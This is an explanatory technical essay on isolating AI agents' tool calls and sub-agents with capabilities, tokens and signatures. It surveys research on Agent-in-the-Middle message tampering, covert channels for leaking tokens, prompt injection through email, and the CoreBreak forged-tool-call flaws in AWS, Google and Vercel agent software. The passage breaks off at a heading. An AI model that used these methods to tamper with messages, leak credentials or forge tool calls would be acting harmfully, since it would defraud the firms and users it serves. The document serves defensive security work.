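# Capability-based isolation of AI agents' tool calls and sub-agents

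## Interception inside an AI agent, and what a capability is

Capability-based security is an approach to access control in which a program can use a resource only if it holds an unforgeable reference to it. This reference, called a capability, both identifies the resource and grants permission to use it. Dennis and Van Horn, computer scientists at MIT, introduced the term in 1966 in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*, a design for computers that ran many people's programs side by side. Researchers have since built operating systems, programming languages and token formats on the idea. It is relevant to AI agents because an agent also consists of several programs that constantly pass each other data and should not all be trusted equally.

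An AI agent is a language model with the means to act. The model itself only reads and writes text. Its context is the text it reads before producing its next output. Some of its output consists of tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool and its arguments. The harness, which is ordinary software around the model, assembles the context and executes the calls. An agent may also start other model instances, called sub-agents, which usually have their own contexts. Models, tools, sub-agents and the harness are components that exchange messages. Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which a tool provider runs a server and the harness connects to it as a client.

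### One invoice, from the mailbox to the bank

Suppose a small firm has an office assistant made up of three model instances. The orchestrator receives the user's requests and divides up the work, the mail reader searches the firm's mailbox, and the payments sub-agent sends money through the bank's tool. The builder chose the easiest design, so everything runs in one process, including a calendar plug-in that has nothing to do with invoices. All messages sit in one shared list, and the harness finds tools by name.

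On Monday the user asks the assistant to pay whatever is due this week. One invoice is due, for €1,840 from a paper supplier. The harness handles every message, so the last column omits it.

| Message | From and to | Content | Who else could touch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | User to orchestrator | "Pay whatever is due this week" | Calendar plug-in |
| Search order | Orchestrator to mail reader | Which invoices to find, which fields to return | Calendar plug-in |
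| Search call | Mail reader to mail tool | Search terms | Calendar plug-in; any tool registered under the mail tool's name |
| Mail text | Mail tool to mail reader | The supplier's email | Calendar plug-in; outsiders write the text itself |
| Invoice record | Mail reader to orchestrator | Supplier, amount, account number, due date | Calendar plug-in |
| Payment order | Orchestrator to payments sub-agent | Whom to pay, how much, from which account | Calendar plug-in |
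| Transfer call | Payments sub-agent to bank tool | The same, as arguments | Calendar plug-in; any tool registered under the bank tool's name |
| Receipt | Bank tool to payments sub-agent, then orchestrator | Confirmation and new balance | Calendar plug-in |

Interception means that one component reads, alters, forges or redirects a call or message that belongs to another. The plug-in reads a message if it copies the receipt from the list, which gives it the firm's bank balance. It alters a message if it changes the account number in the invoice record after the mail reader writes it and before the orchestrator picks it up; the supplier's name and the amount still look right. Forging needs no original message. The plug-in appends a payment order with the orchestrator's name in the sender field, and the payments sub-agent cannot tell it from a real one. Redirecting changes the destination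 but not the content. If the plug-in registers a second tool under the bank tool's name, and the harness picks whichever tool registered last, a correct transfer call goes to the wrong program.

The usual defenses each cover only some of these attacks. Encryption prevents others from reading a message, and a signature reveals altering and forging but does not hide the message's contents. Neither helps much against redirecting if the sender looks up the recipient and its key under a name that someone else controls. A channel token, a capability for one message path, protects against all four attacks if the software enforcing it works. A component cannot send or receive on the path without the token, and the sender has no name to look up because the token designates the destination.

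A bad payment can also happen without interception. The email may be a fake with a fraudster's account number, or it may contain a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants in an agent's input and that the model follows as an instruction. In both cases the email arrives exactly as its author sent it, and no component has interfered with another's message. Capabilities can limit what a misled mail reader can do next, but they can't ensure that an email is true.

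### Access lists and ambient authority

Most computers instead attach an access list to each resource, naming the users who may read or change it, and the operating system checks the requester's identity against that list. In a table with a row for every program and a column for every resource, an access list is one column and a program's capabilities are one row. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that the two schemes are not equivalent, and calls the belief that they hold the same information in a different order the Equivalence Myth. Two of the several reasons it gives matter a good deal for agents.

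One reason is that a program under an access list must designate the resource by a name, such as a file name, which travels separately from the permission, whereas a capability keeps the two together. The other is that access lists distinguish programs less finely. Somebody has to keep a list up to date, and running programs appear and vanish too quickly for that, so in practice the lists name user accounts. Sub-agents are just as short-lived, and a payments sub-agent may exist for only forty seconds. An access list would most likely name the firm's account or the assistant as a whole, which would give the mail reader every right that the payments sub-agent has. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved formally that access control systems and object capabilities are fundamentally different.

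Access lists usually go together with ambient authority, which Miller and colleagues define as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. For example, when a Unix program opens a file, it gives the file's name but no credential, and whether the request succeeds depends on the account the program runs under.

*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post by the security vendor Semgrep, argues that MCP clients have recreated this situation. A client that connects to a file server, a database, a mail server and a command shell has the combined powers of all four, and the model can call any of the tools regardless of what text prompted the call. A sentence injected into an email can therefore lead to a shell command. A server can also ask the client to run the model on a prompt the server supplies, a feature called sampling. The specification recommends human approval for such requests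 but doesn't require it. If a client approves them automatically, a remote server can trigger calls to local tools that it could never reach itself. The post argues for Semgrep's own protocol extension and reports no measurements, but its point about combined powers doesn't depend on them, because it follows from giving one model access to every tool.

### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy describes an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. He calls the story "nearly true". A compiler in a directory named SYSX kept statistics about its use in a file there, (SYSX)STAT, so the operators gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory. The billing records were in the same directory, in (SYSX)BILL. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output, and a user who had learned the name of the billing file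 supplied it. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for the directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Having the compiler check file names doesn't solve the problem. It can't refuse names in other directories, because users have good reason to send output there. It can't refuse all names in SYSX either, because the programmers wrote the code before that name existed, and some users have legitimate access to the directory. Refusing only (SYSX)BILL leaves the other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a system call that let a program declare which of its two authorities it was using, but soon found applications that needed more than two. By then the rule for opening a file had fourteen "ands" and "ors".

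According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the operators and the user, but could not specify which one it was using for a given write. With capabilities, the compiler would start with one for the statistics file, and the user would pass it another for the debugging file. A user without a capability for the billing file could not designate it. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* describe the Unix version of this remedy, in which a launcher with little authority of its own opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler.

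The payments sub-agent is a deputy of the same sort. Suppose its bank credential covers both the firm's operating account and its tax reserve, and it receives payment orders as text. Anyone who can influence the wording of an order could then drain the reserve. In a capability design, the order would carry a capability to pay this supplier up to €1,840, once, from the operating account. The orchestrator would derive this weaker capability from a broader one, a step called attenuation. It should also take the payee from the firm's register of suppliers, where each entry is a capability that a person approved, because an account number in an email is only text.

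Miller and colleagues note that removing ambient authority makes it possible to avoid confused deputies but doesn't guarantee it. A deputy that tries every capability it holds until one works is as easy to misuse as before. The deputy has to use each capability only for the purpose for which it received it. Conventional code can do this by keeping two capabilities in separate variables. But a model that chooses between two payment capabilities based on what it has just read can rely only on its context, part of which an attacker may have written.

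Semgrep's proposed tool call has a related weakness, because it carries a file path and a capability identifier in separate fields and the server must check that they match. In Miller and colleagues' terms, this is a key presented at a lock, since the path can still name a file the caller has no authority to use. They rate key-like schemes as better than access lists for avoiding confused deputies, and references that combine a resource's name with the authority to use it as best.

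### How a component can come by a reference

The strictest version of the idea is the object-capability model. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, defines a reference as an indivisible combination of the designation of an object, permission to access it and the means to do so. A capability is a reference to anything other than plain data. The definition excludes data because only knowledge limits access to it. For example, anyone who can work out an account number has it.

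Objects in this model affect one another only by sending messages along references, and an object can come to hold a reference in just four ways. In the office assistant they look like this:

- Initial conditions. When the assistant starts, the orchestrator already holds references to the mail tool and the bank tool.
- Creation, which Miller calls parenthood. The orchestrator starts a payments sub-agent, and at that moment it alone holds a reference to the new sub-agent.
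- Endowment. The orchestrator can give the sub-agent a reference to the bank tool at birth, because it holds one itself.
- Introduction. The orchestrator holds references to both sub-agents, so it can send the mail reader a message that contains a reference to the payments sub-agent.

Miller derives the slogan "only connectivity begets connectivity" from these rules. If no chain of references joins two groups of components, nothing that happens inside either group can join them. This gives the assistant a guarantee that doesn't depend on how any model behaves. As long as the orchestrator never introduces the mail reader to the payments sub-agent, and nothing else holds references to both, the mail reader cannot send a payment order, even if an injected email completely controls the mail reader's output.

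But the orchestrator holds references to both. Miller's rule is that two almost disjoint groups can interact only in the ways that the objects bridging them allow. Here the bridge is a language model that reads the mail reader's invoice record before it writes a payment order. The reference graph shows where the remaining risk is, but not how large it is.

The rules also assume that objects have no other way to gain access. Miller lists what a system must prohibit: forged pointers, direct access to another object's private state, and shared variables that any object can change. C++ fails because a program can turn an arbitrary integer into a pointer, and unrestricted Java fails because it has mutable static variables. The assistant's shared message list fails for the same reason as Java, since any object can write to it without being given a reference.

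A capability in this model is permanent once given, so a payment that should happen only once requires a way to cut off access afterwards. In the standard solution, introduced by David Redell in 1974, the orchestrator gives the sub-agent a reference to a small forwarding object, the caretaker, instead of the bank reference. The caretaker passes messages to the bank only while a switch is on. The orchestrator controls the switch and turns it off after the transfer. The sub-agent still has its reference, but neither that reference nor any copy it passed along reaches the bank any more. Miller adds that the object behind the caretaker must not hand out direct references to itself, or the caller can bypass the switch.

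### Four ways to make a capability unforgeable

All of this collapses if a component can make up a reference. System builders have prevented that in four ways.

The oldest is a table that the operating system keeps. Dennis and Van Horn gave each computation a list of its capabilities, the C-list, and let the program refer to an entry only by its index number. A program can try any index, but it will only reach capabilities it already holds. *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Henry Levy's 1984 history of the field, describes the first machine to run the scheme, a PDP-1 at MIT. It kept the list in memory that programs could neither read nor change. Unix file descriptors, the small numbers that stand for open files, work in much the same way. The number 3 can refer to one file in one process and a different file, or none, in another.

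A programming language can do the same job without the operating system. In a memory-safe language, a program cannot turn a number into a reference, so it can use only the references that other code gave it. This protection is fine-grained and adds little overhead, but it holds only inside one language runtime. When a program sends a reference to another machine, some other mechanism has to represent it.

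Over a network, the simplest representation of a capability is an unguessable number. The server generates a long random number, stores it next to the resource, and serves whoever presents it. Suppose an attacker makes a billion guesses a second for a year against a 128-bit random number. That is about 3.15 × 10¹⁶ guesses out of 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possibilities, so the chance of success is about 9 in 10²³. If a million valid numbers are in circulation and any of them would work, the chance is still only about 9 in 10¹⁷. These odds depend on all 128 bits being unpredictable. If the server builds the number from a clock reading and only 32 bits are unpredictable, the same attacker can try every possibility in a little over four seconds.

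A cryptographic signature removes the need to store a secret for each resource. The issuer writes down the resource and the permitted action, then signs the text. Any server that knows the issuer's public key can check the signature, and changing a single character of the text invalidates it. Miller and colleagues use SPKI, a certificate format from the 1990s, as their example and observe that the holder of a certificate can give a copy to anyone.

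### Bearer tokens and bound tokens

That remark describes the main division among the four. The holder of a table entry or a language reference never has it as text, whereas an unguessable number or a signed certificate is a string of bits that can be copied wherever data can. In 1984 the security researcher Earl Boebert used this to argue that capability systems cannot stop secrets from passing to lower levels: a low-ranking program stores its write capability in a memory segment that a high-ranking program may read, and the high-ranking program then uses that capability to write secrets to the lower level. Miller and colleagues answered that the attack works only where a system cannot distinguish capabilities from data, and that most capability systems can.

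Nearly everything that passes between an AI agent's components is text. If the harness puts a payment token into a model's context, the model can copy it into an email, a search query or a log file, and an attacker can try to make it do so by injecting an instruction.

A bearer token works for anyone who has a copy. A bound token works only with a particular key, session or agent identity, which a thief doesn't have. Typically, the issuer records the holder's public key inside the token, and the holder signs each request with the matching private key. The server checks the token, then the signature, then that the request contains a fresh number, so that nobody can simply replay an old request. The private key stays in the harness, outside any model's context, so a copied token is useless by itself.

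The orchestrator can't hand a bound token to a sub-agent; somebody has to issue a new one for the sub-agent's key. Binding also doesn't prevent misuse by the rightful holder. If an email leads the payments sub-agent to request a bad transfer, the harness signs the request and every check passes.

### The channels nobody provided

So far the question has been who may use the paths that the builder provided. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. He asks whether the program can still pass that data to the program's owner when all unauthorized access is already impossible.

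A confined program can leak data to its owner in many ways. If it has memory, it can keep the data until its owner calls it. It can write a file, send a message, or encode a few bits in the bill that its owner receives for the job. One of Lampson's examples needs only permission to read. On a system that stops one program from writing to a file while another has it open for reading, the confined program holds a file open to signal a one and closes it to signal a zero. The owner's program reads the signal by trying to open the same file for writing. Two more files serve as clocks, so that sender and receiver can take turns. The confined program can also vary its load on the machine, and another program can detect the slowdown. That signal is noisy, but a suitable code gets the data through at some rate, however small the effect.

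Lampson reserved the term covert channel for paths like this last one, which nobody intended for communication, and classed the locked-file trick as a misuse of storage. Later usage is broader. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, a document from the Multics operating system project, applies the term to any system state that one process can affect and another can sense, such as a shared table that a process fills up. In the office assistant, the mail reader and the calendar plug-in might share a limit on calls per minute. The mail reader could then signal to the plug-in by using up the limit or leaving it alone, and the plug-in could tell which by whether its own calls fail.

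Lampson's remedies apply to agents too. A confined program should keep nothing from one call to the next, so the mail reader needs a fresh context for every job. The caller should determine what goes into the legitimate channels, so the orchestrator accepts only an amount, a date and an entry in the supplier register, and the harness rejects free text. The system should also make the covert channels behave as the caller specifies, for example by releasing every reply after the same delay. Lampson conceded that this could take a lot of resources and suggested limiting the channel's capacity as a less demanding alternative. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in a 1975 paper that storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert ones seems to carry an unreasonable performance penalty.

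Covert channels mostly threaten secrecy. They let a sender with access to data leak it to a receiver that watches for the signal. They largely leave intact the protection against altering, forging and redirecting, because a delayed reply doesn't cause a bank tool to make a transfer. The one exception depends on how the builder made the capabilities unforgeable. If they are bearer tokens, a covert channel can leak authority as well as information. Suppose the mail reader can choose among eight reply delays that the plug-in can tell apart. Each reply then carries three bits, so the mail reader can leak a 128-bit token in 43 replies, and the plug-in can then use it. If a capability is instead an entry in an operating system's table, the mail reader could leak the entry's index in the same way, but the plug-in couldn't use it.

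## Messages altered between agents

In the simplest version of the office assistant, every component runs in one process. If the firm instead rents the mail reader from one company and the payments sub-agent from another, their messages cross a network. Someone who intercepts a message on its way to the orchestrator could then change the account number in the invoice record without breaking into any of the agents.

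### The Agent-in-the-Middle experiments

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured what an attacker in that position can achieve. In the paper's attack, Agent-in-the-Middle, the attacker can read and change the messages that one victim agent receives, but has no access to the agents themselves, their tools or any other link. The attacker knows the task, but not how the agents are connected or which models they run.

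A language model outside the system tampers with the messages. It reads each intercepted message, evaluates how far its previous instruction advanced the attacker's goal, and writes a new instruction for the victim. The victim's reply then affects the other agents.

The experiments used AutoGen and Camel, two toolkits for building groups of agents that converse, with GPT-4o as the default model for every agent and for the attacker. He and colleagues connected the agents in four layouts:

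- Chain. Three agents each pass their work to the next, and the last one answers. The victim is the second.
- Tree. Two parents have two children each. Children of the same parent discuss the task and report upwards, and the parents settle the answer. The victim is one child.
- Complete. Three agents all talk to each other, and a separate model draws the answer from the discussion. The victim is the second to speak.
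- Random. Four agents get new connections for every task, and a separate model again draws the answer.

The tasks were biology and physics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and short programming problems from HumanEval and MBPP. The attacker's two goals were to cause a specific wrong output and to make the system refuse the task. The wrong output on MMLU was the answer shifted by four letters, so that A became E. On the programming problems, it was code with an added function that scans the names of the user's files.

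The attack succeeded more than 40% of the time in all 64 combinations of toolkit, layout, dataset and goal in the main experiment. Inserting the extra function worked in at least 73.1% of cases, probably because the program still did what the user wanted and nothing prompted the agents to reject it. Changing a correct exam answer was harder. On biology questions in AutoGen, it worked 93.1% of the time in the chain layout but only 40.7% in the tree layout.

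The layout determines which other agents receive unaltered messages. In the chain, the last agent receives only what the victim passes on, so it never sees the first agent's correct analysis directly. In the tree, three of the four children receive their messages intact, and the attacker loses its influence once the children report to their parent. In the complete layout, honest agents can challenge a strange answer. The attack's success also depends on which agent is attacked. In AutoGen's complete layout, attacking the third speaker instead of the second raised the success rate from 43.9% to 95.3%, since little time remains for other agents to object. In the tree, attacking a parent instead of a child raised it from 40.7% to 67.4%.

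The 40% floor also depends on forceful wording. With the least persuasive of three attack prompts, the attack's success rate on the biology questions in AutoGen's complete layout fell to 13.6%. The attack never succeeded against the chief executive or chief product officer in ChatDev, an existing system of agents that write software together. He and colleagues attribute this to the fact that ChatDev fixes the goal and output of each phase in advance. The attack still succeeded 45.4% to 69.3% of the time against ChatDev's technology officer and programmer, which take part in the coding. Limiting the invoice record to fixed fields would help the office assistant in a similar way, although those fields could still hold a wrong amount.

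It is less clear that some layouts are generally safer. In *MIRROR*, Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the attack from its published description, because the original code was unavailable, and ran it on a different model, Gemma-4-31B. The percentages below are success rates on MMLU questions.

| Experiment | Chain | Tree | Complete | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, biology, AutoGen | 93.1 | 40.7 | 43.9 | 51.5 |
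| Lun and colleagues, science and mathematics, AutoGen | 20.1 | 57.9 | 83.7 | 78.2 |
| Lun and colleagues, science and mathematics, Camel | 89.8 | 1.4 | 26.6 | 3.1 |

In AutoGen the chain went from the weakest layout to the strongest. These results don't contradict each other, because the experiments differ in their models, questions and attack prompts, and Lun and colleagues count any wrong answer that the tampering causes. But they give builders little reason to expect that rearranging the agents will protect a system.

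Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, made the tampering harder to notice. They trained a small model to plan edits over several rounds of conversation and required each altered message to stay close to the original in meaning and wording. The attack succeeded in 71.8% to 95.3% of cases. When another language model inspected all the messages, the attack scored 67.5% to 82.6% for stealth, against 29.6% to 48.5% for the version of Agent-in-the-Middle that aims at a specific output. Comparing success rates somewhat favors the new attack, because it chooses its own goal for each task and the figures for Agent-in-the-Middle average over its weaker prompts. Still, given the stealth scores, asking a model to spot altered messages is probably a poor main defense.

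All three studies give the attacker access to the messages, so they show how much damage tampering does but not how often an attacker could gain that access.

### Encryption that ends at the gateway

TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, encrypts the traffic between two machines and detects changes to it. It would stop an eavesdropper on the network, the attacker He and colleagues mainly had in mind, but not an intermediary that is itself one end of the connection.

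Such intermediaries are common. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes LLM API routers, services that give an agent one address for many model providers. The agent connects to the router over TLS. The router decrypts the request, chooses a provider, attaches its own credential for that provider and forwards the request over a second TLS connection. The prompt, the response and every tool input and output therefore exist in plaintext inside the router. The agent can't tell whether the router returned the provider's exact response. If the payments sub-agent reached its model this way, the router could change the account number in a transfer call that the model proposed, even though both connections were encrypted.

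With an end-to-end signature, the mail reader's harness signs the invoice record and the orchestrator's harness checks the signature, so a gateway in between can't change the record unnoticed. The signed text should also name the recipient and include a serial number, or the gateway could deliver last month's invoice again. The gateway can still read the record or withhold it.

*AEX* (2026) applies the same idea to model APIs. An issuer signs an attestation for the response, and the client checks it against the request it actually sent. Models often return their output in pieces as they generate it, so the scheme also detects whether someone has inserted, deleted or reordered pieces, or cut off the end. Some gateways change requests for good reasons, such as filling in default settings, and the client can choose how strictly the attestation must match its request. A looser setting presumably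 also gives a dishonest gateway more room to alter requests.

The obstacle is key management, because somebody has to issue, store and replace a key for every agent across companies that run their agents independently. Lun and colleagues add that agent software is prone to leaking its context, though this seems less serious if the key stays in the harness.

### Copies over several routes

MIRROR, the system that Lun and colleagues propose, detects tampering without keys. The sender transmits the same message through several gateways or other routes, and the receiver accepts it only if a majority of the routes deliver the same version.

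Suppose the mail reader uses five routes. It encodes the finished invoice record as one exact sequence of bytes and computes a digest, a 32-byte fingerprint of those bytes. Three routes carry the record and the digest, and two carry only the digest. The orchestrator counts how many routes delivered each digest. If at least three delivered the same one, it takes the record from any route whose copy matches that digest. Otherwise it rejects the message. A route that delivers nothing in time still counts towards the five, so an attacker can't lower the threshold by holding messages back.

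An attacker who controls a route can replace the record and compute a new digest to match, so a matching digest alone doesn't show that the record is authentic. But an attacker who controls two of the five routes can produce at most two votes for a false record, and the three honest routes outvote them. Three routes carry the full record, so at least one of those is honest. In general, the scheme uses 2*t* + 1 routes, sends the full message on *t* + 1 of them, and tolerates up to *t* dishonest routes.

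With five routes, the attack's success rate fell to 0% in every layout, on both toolkits and all three datasets, when the attacker held a minority of the routes, and rose to 100% when the attacker held a majority. Lun and colleagues point out that this follows from the design, so the test mostly checks that the software works. When MetaGPT, a software-writing system, was tested with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attack's success rate fell from 90% on HumanEval and 100% on MBPP to zero. MIRROR needed no extra model output, whereas having a language model judge each message multiplied token use by 35. In the tests with AutoGen and Camel, the judge also blocked up to 44.2% of harmless outputs. MIRROR uses extra bandwidth and adds delay, but the experiments did not measure the delay.

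The defense depends on the routes failing independently. If all five run through one provider, compromising that provider compromises all five. If the routes are split two, two and one among three providers, no single provider carries a majority of them. But two providers with different names may resell the same infrastructure, and the firm may have no way to find out. The experiments did not test whether routes fail independently, because all the routes shared one backend.

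MIRROR also doesn't protect against a compromised agent. If a prompt injection makes the mail reader record a fraudster's account number, the mail reader sends the same false record over all five routes, so the copies agree. MIRROR also weakens confidentiality, since three routes carry the invoice in plaintext instead of one. Lun and colleagues say that signatures are the better choice where keys are already in place. The scheme therefore suits a fairly narrow case, a firm that can find independent gateways but can't manage keys.

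### Admitting one agent to another

Signatures and repeated copies protect a message from alteration, but they don't restrict who can send one. A stranger's payment order can carry a valid signature. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with tokens that let one agent contact another. In the office assistant, the orchestrator would need such a token before it could send the payments sub-agent anything.

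1. Registration. The user opens an account with a central service, the Provider, which relies on an outside identity service to confirm that the user is a real person. The user then registers both agents. For each one, the user creates a long-term access key and a batch of one-time keys, then signs the agent's network address and the public half of each key. The agent keeps the private halves.
2. Contact policy. The user lists which agents may contact the payments sub-agent and how many one-time keys each may receive. The most specific rule applies. If one rule grants 25 keys to any agent at a company and another grants 15 to Alice's calendar agent there, that agent gets 15. An agent that matches no rule gets none.
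3. One-time key. The orchestrator asks the Provider for access to the payments sub-agent. If the policy allows it, the Provider deducts one key from the orchestrator's allowance and returns that key's public half with the sub-agent's address and certificate. The orchestrator checks the user's signatures, so a false address would not pass.
4. Access token. The orchestrator connects to the payments sub-agent over TLS, both check each other's certificates, and the orchestrator presents the one-time key. The two agents derive a shared secret, and the sub-agent uses it to encrypt a token containing a random number, the time of issue, an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and the orchestrator's public access key.
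5. Use. The orchestrator attaches the token to every request. The sub-agent checks that it issued the token to this agent, that the token hasn't expired and that its quota isn't used up. After that the orchestrator needs a new one-time key.

The shared secret in step 4 comes from a Diffie–Hellman exchange. Let *a* be the private half of the one-time key and *b* the private half of the orchestrator's access key. The public halves are *g*ᵃ and *g*ᵇ, calculated modulo a large prime. The sub-agent raises *g*ᵇ to the power *a*, the orchestrator raises *g*ᵃ to the power *b*, and both get *g*ᵃᵇ. Someone who sees only the public halves can't feasibly calculate *g*ᵃᵇ.

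This token is bound to one agent, so the payments sub-agent refuses a copy from any other agent. Syros and colleagues tested SAGA against eight kinds of misuse, and it blocked seven, including stolen tokens, expired tokens and impersonation. In the eighth, a malicious agent held a valid token of its own, and the victim accepted its requests until the token expired or reached its quota. SAGA therefore limits this attack but doesn't prevent it. The same is true if a thief obtains an agent's private keys along with its token.

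The cost is small next to the time a model needs. Obtaining a token takes one round trip to the Provider and about 7 milliseconds of cryptography, so *m* requests with a quota of *Q* cost

(round trip + 7 ms) × ⌈*m* / *Q*⌉.

If the round trip takes 150 milliseconds, 100 requests with a quota of ten need ten tokens and take 1.57 seconds, or about 16 milliseconds per request. A quota of one would raise that to 157 milliseconds per request, but a compromised agent could make only one request before contacting the Provider again. Syros and colleagues report an overhead of 0.165 seconds per task with the two agents and the Provider on three continents. The shortest of their three tasks, filing an expense report, took about 28 seconds, so the overhead was about 0.6% of that time.

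At the NDSS security conference in 2026, Syros and colleagues added a formal proof, produced with automated tools, that SAGA's protocol authenticates agents and keeps their communication secret from an attacker who can intercept and fabricate messages. They estimated that seven database partitions could serve about 270 million agents. They also stated that SAGA does not aim to defend against prompt injection, so a misled orchestrator can still send a payment order with a valid token. Unlike tokens that authorise particular tool calls, SAGA's token doesn't limit which payment the orchestrator may order.

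SAGA relies on TLS to protect messages from being altered. Because the agents check each other's certificates, a gateway can't insert itself into the connection without one of their private keys. But this only works if the agents can reach each other directly, and the design assumes that every agent has a public network address. A firm whose agents must communicate through a gateway can't use SAGA without modifying it.

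The design also depends heavily on the Provider. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) shows that a compromised Provider can hand out extra one-time keys, skip the identity check or silently discard a user's request to revoke an agent. Two of its three authors also worked on SAGA. The paper's strongest remedy runs the Provider as a group of replicas and requires a quorum of honest ones for each operation. This reduces throughput to about 1% of the original for the most common requests. Monitoring the Provider's logs keeps about 95% of the throughput, and having auditing agents send the Provider test queries keeps about 85%. These two measures detect misbehavior with high probability, but possibly only after an unauthorized agent has gained access.

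### A valid token on the wrong connection

An attacker can misuse a token that works only with a private key by relaying the holder's proof that it has the key. Suppose the payments sub-agent connects to a malicious gateway that it mistakes for the bank. The gateway opens its own connection to the real bank, which asks for a signature on a fresh random number. The gateway passes the number to the sub-agent, which signs it, and then forwards the signature and the token to the bank. Both are genuine and the number is fresh, so if the bank checks nothing else and then trusts whatever arrives on that connection, the gateway can order transfers as if it were the sub-agent.

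Channel binding prevents this by tying the proof to a specific connection. The two ends of a TLS connection can each calculate a value from the secrets they share, and a different connection produces a different value. The sub-agent signs the value for its connection to the gateway. The bank calculates the value for its own connection to the gateway, finds that the two differ, and refuses the token. It has to refuse even though the token and signature are genuine, because they show only that the sub-agent is at the end of some connection, not this one.

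*A Verifier-Side Acceptance Profile for Channel-Bound Agent Identity and Authorization* (Okutomi, 2026) extends this check from the connection to the whole request. It is an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardizes internet protocols, and is still a work in progress. It defines context diversion as accepting valid credentials for a different service, task or target than the one intended. To prevent this, the bank would have to confirm that the token, the proof of the key, the connection and its own policy all describe the same interaction, and take the expected values from its own trusted policy, not from the sender's description. Otherwise a gateway could present a token for the operating account with a request to empty the tax reserve, and label the request as an ordinary supplier payment.

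Channel binding also rejects honest gateways, since they too create two separate connections. Okutomi's direct method requires the bank to share a TLS connection with the agent itself. If a gateway terminates that connection, the proposal requires a separate set of rules, and without them the bank must not treat the gateway as the agent.

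## Forged tool calls in Amazon, Google and Vercel software

Signatures, bound tokens and channel binding protect a tool call after it leaves the harness. They are only enough if the harness sends only calls its own model proposed. If someone else gets a call into the payments sub-agent's harness, the harness signs it like any other and the bank accepts it.

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, the founders of the company Stealth, showed that attackers could forge tool calls in products from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Vercel, which makes tools for web developers. They call the pattern CoreBreak. According to The Hacker News (2026), several of the attack paths bypass the model altogether.

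### The missing check

In normal operation, an agent repeats four steps.

1. The harness sends the model the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and a list of available tools.
2. The model returns a tool call.
3. The harness runs the tool with the arguments in the call.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again.

The vulnerable software didn't check, before step 3, that the call came from step 2. It treated data in the right format as proof that the model had made the call, but anyone who knows the format of a tool call can write one.

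With prompt injection, the attacker has to get the model to propose the tool call. A forged call never passes through the model, so the developer's instructions, the model's training to refuse harmful requests and any filter on its output have no effect. The attacker is limited only by what the agent's tools can do.

A harness sometimes legitimately needs to run a call that the model didn't just make. Agents often pause between steps 2 and 3, for example while a person decides whether to approve a payment, and the harness must later continue with the earlier call. This is safe if the harness stored that call itself, but not if it reads the call from a conversation history that other people can write to, because it can't verify where the call came from. Google's flaws arose in this way, and Amazon's apparently did too.

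| Software | What an attacker needs | What the software accepted as proof | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore harness | A login with access to the harness | A tool call in the last message of a request | 8.6 | On AWS's servers by 31 July 2026 |
| Google Agent Development Kit for Python | A way to add or change events in the session history | An approval message | 9.3 | Version 2.5.0, 16 July 2026 |
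| Vercel's packages for Codex and OpenCode | Untrusted code in the sandbox, on Linux, during a session with a tool on the host | A file path in a process's command line | 6.3 for each package | Versions 1.0.29 and 1.0.28, 10 July 2026 |

The severity scores use version 4.0 of CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10. They reflect how easy an attack is and how much damage it could do, not how often attacks happen.

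### Amazon AgentCore and the Strands code

AgentCore includes a harness that AWS runs for its customers. It receives a list of messages from a customer's application and calls the model and the tools. According to AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), the harness could run a tool without calling the model if the last message contained a tool call. Only authenticated users could do this, and only with tools the customer had configured. If the office assistant ran on this harness, an employee allowed to ask it questions could have ordered a transfer to any account the bank tool accepts.

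AWS now rejects any request whose last message contains a tool call from the caller, and customers didn't have to change anything. But some tools run in the customer's own application, so the caller still has to send back their results. AWS's *Security and access controls* explains that the harness stores the model's call and accepts only a result that matches a pending one. *CoreBreak*, an independent analysis by trackr.live, describes an apparently earlier arrangement in which the caller returned both the model's call and the result. Storing the call is safer because the caller can't change it.

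The caller may still be able to choose the model. AWS warns that anyone who can set certain options in a request can redirect it to a different model or provider. An attacker could presumably send it to their own server, which would return any tool call they want. The harness would receive a genuine reply, but from the wrong model. AWS leaves customers to remove these options from requests by people they don't fully trust.

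The fix doesn't cover Strands, the open-source toolkit that Ingber and Ivgi say AWS used to build the harness. If the last message contains a tool call, the Python version of Strands skips the model and runs the tool. The Hacker News found that code still in place on 5 August 2026. A change proposed in April would have removed the shortcut, but it was closed on 19 June without being merged. The researchers report that AWS considers the behavior the customer's responsibility and responded by changing the documentation.

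AWS has a reasonable case. trackr.live points out that the shortcut lets an agent resume an interrupted task and is safe as long as only the toolkit writes the message history. But Strands also has a narrower rule that restores a call only if the agent itself stored it before an interruption, which suggests that at least some agents could do without the shortcut.

Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* advises developers to build the history from their own application's data. A developer who must accept history from outside should remove messages with tool calls from the end until the last message has none, because the message before a deleted one may also contain a call. Forged tool results are still a risk. A fake receipt stating that the transfer failed wouldn't run any tool directly, but it could lead the payments sub-agent to pay the invoice again.

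### Google and forged approvals

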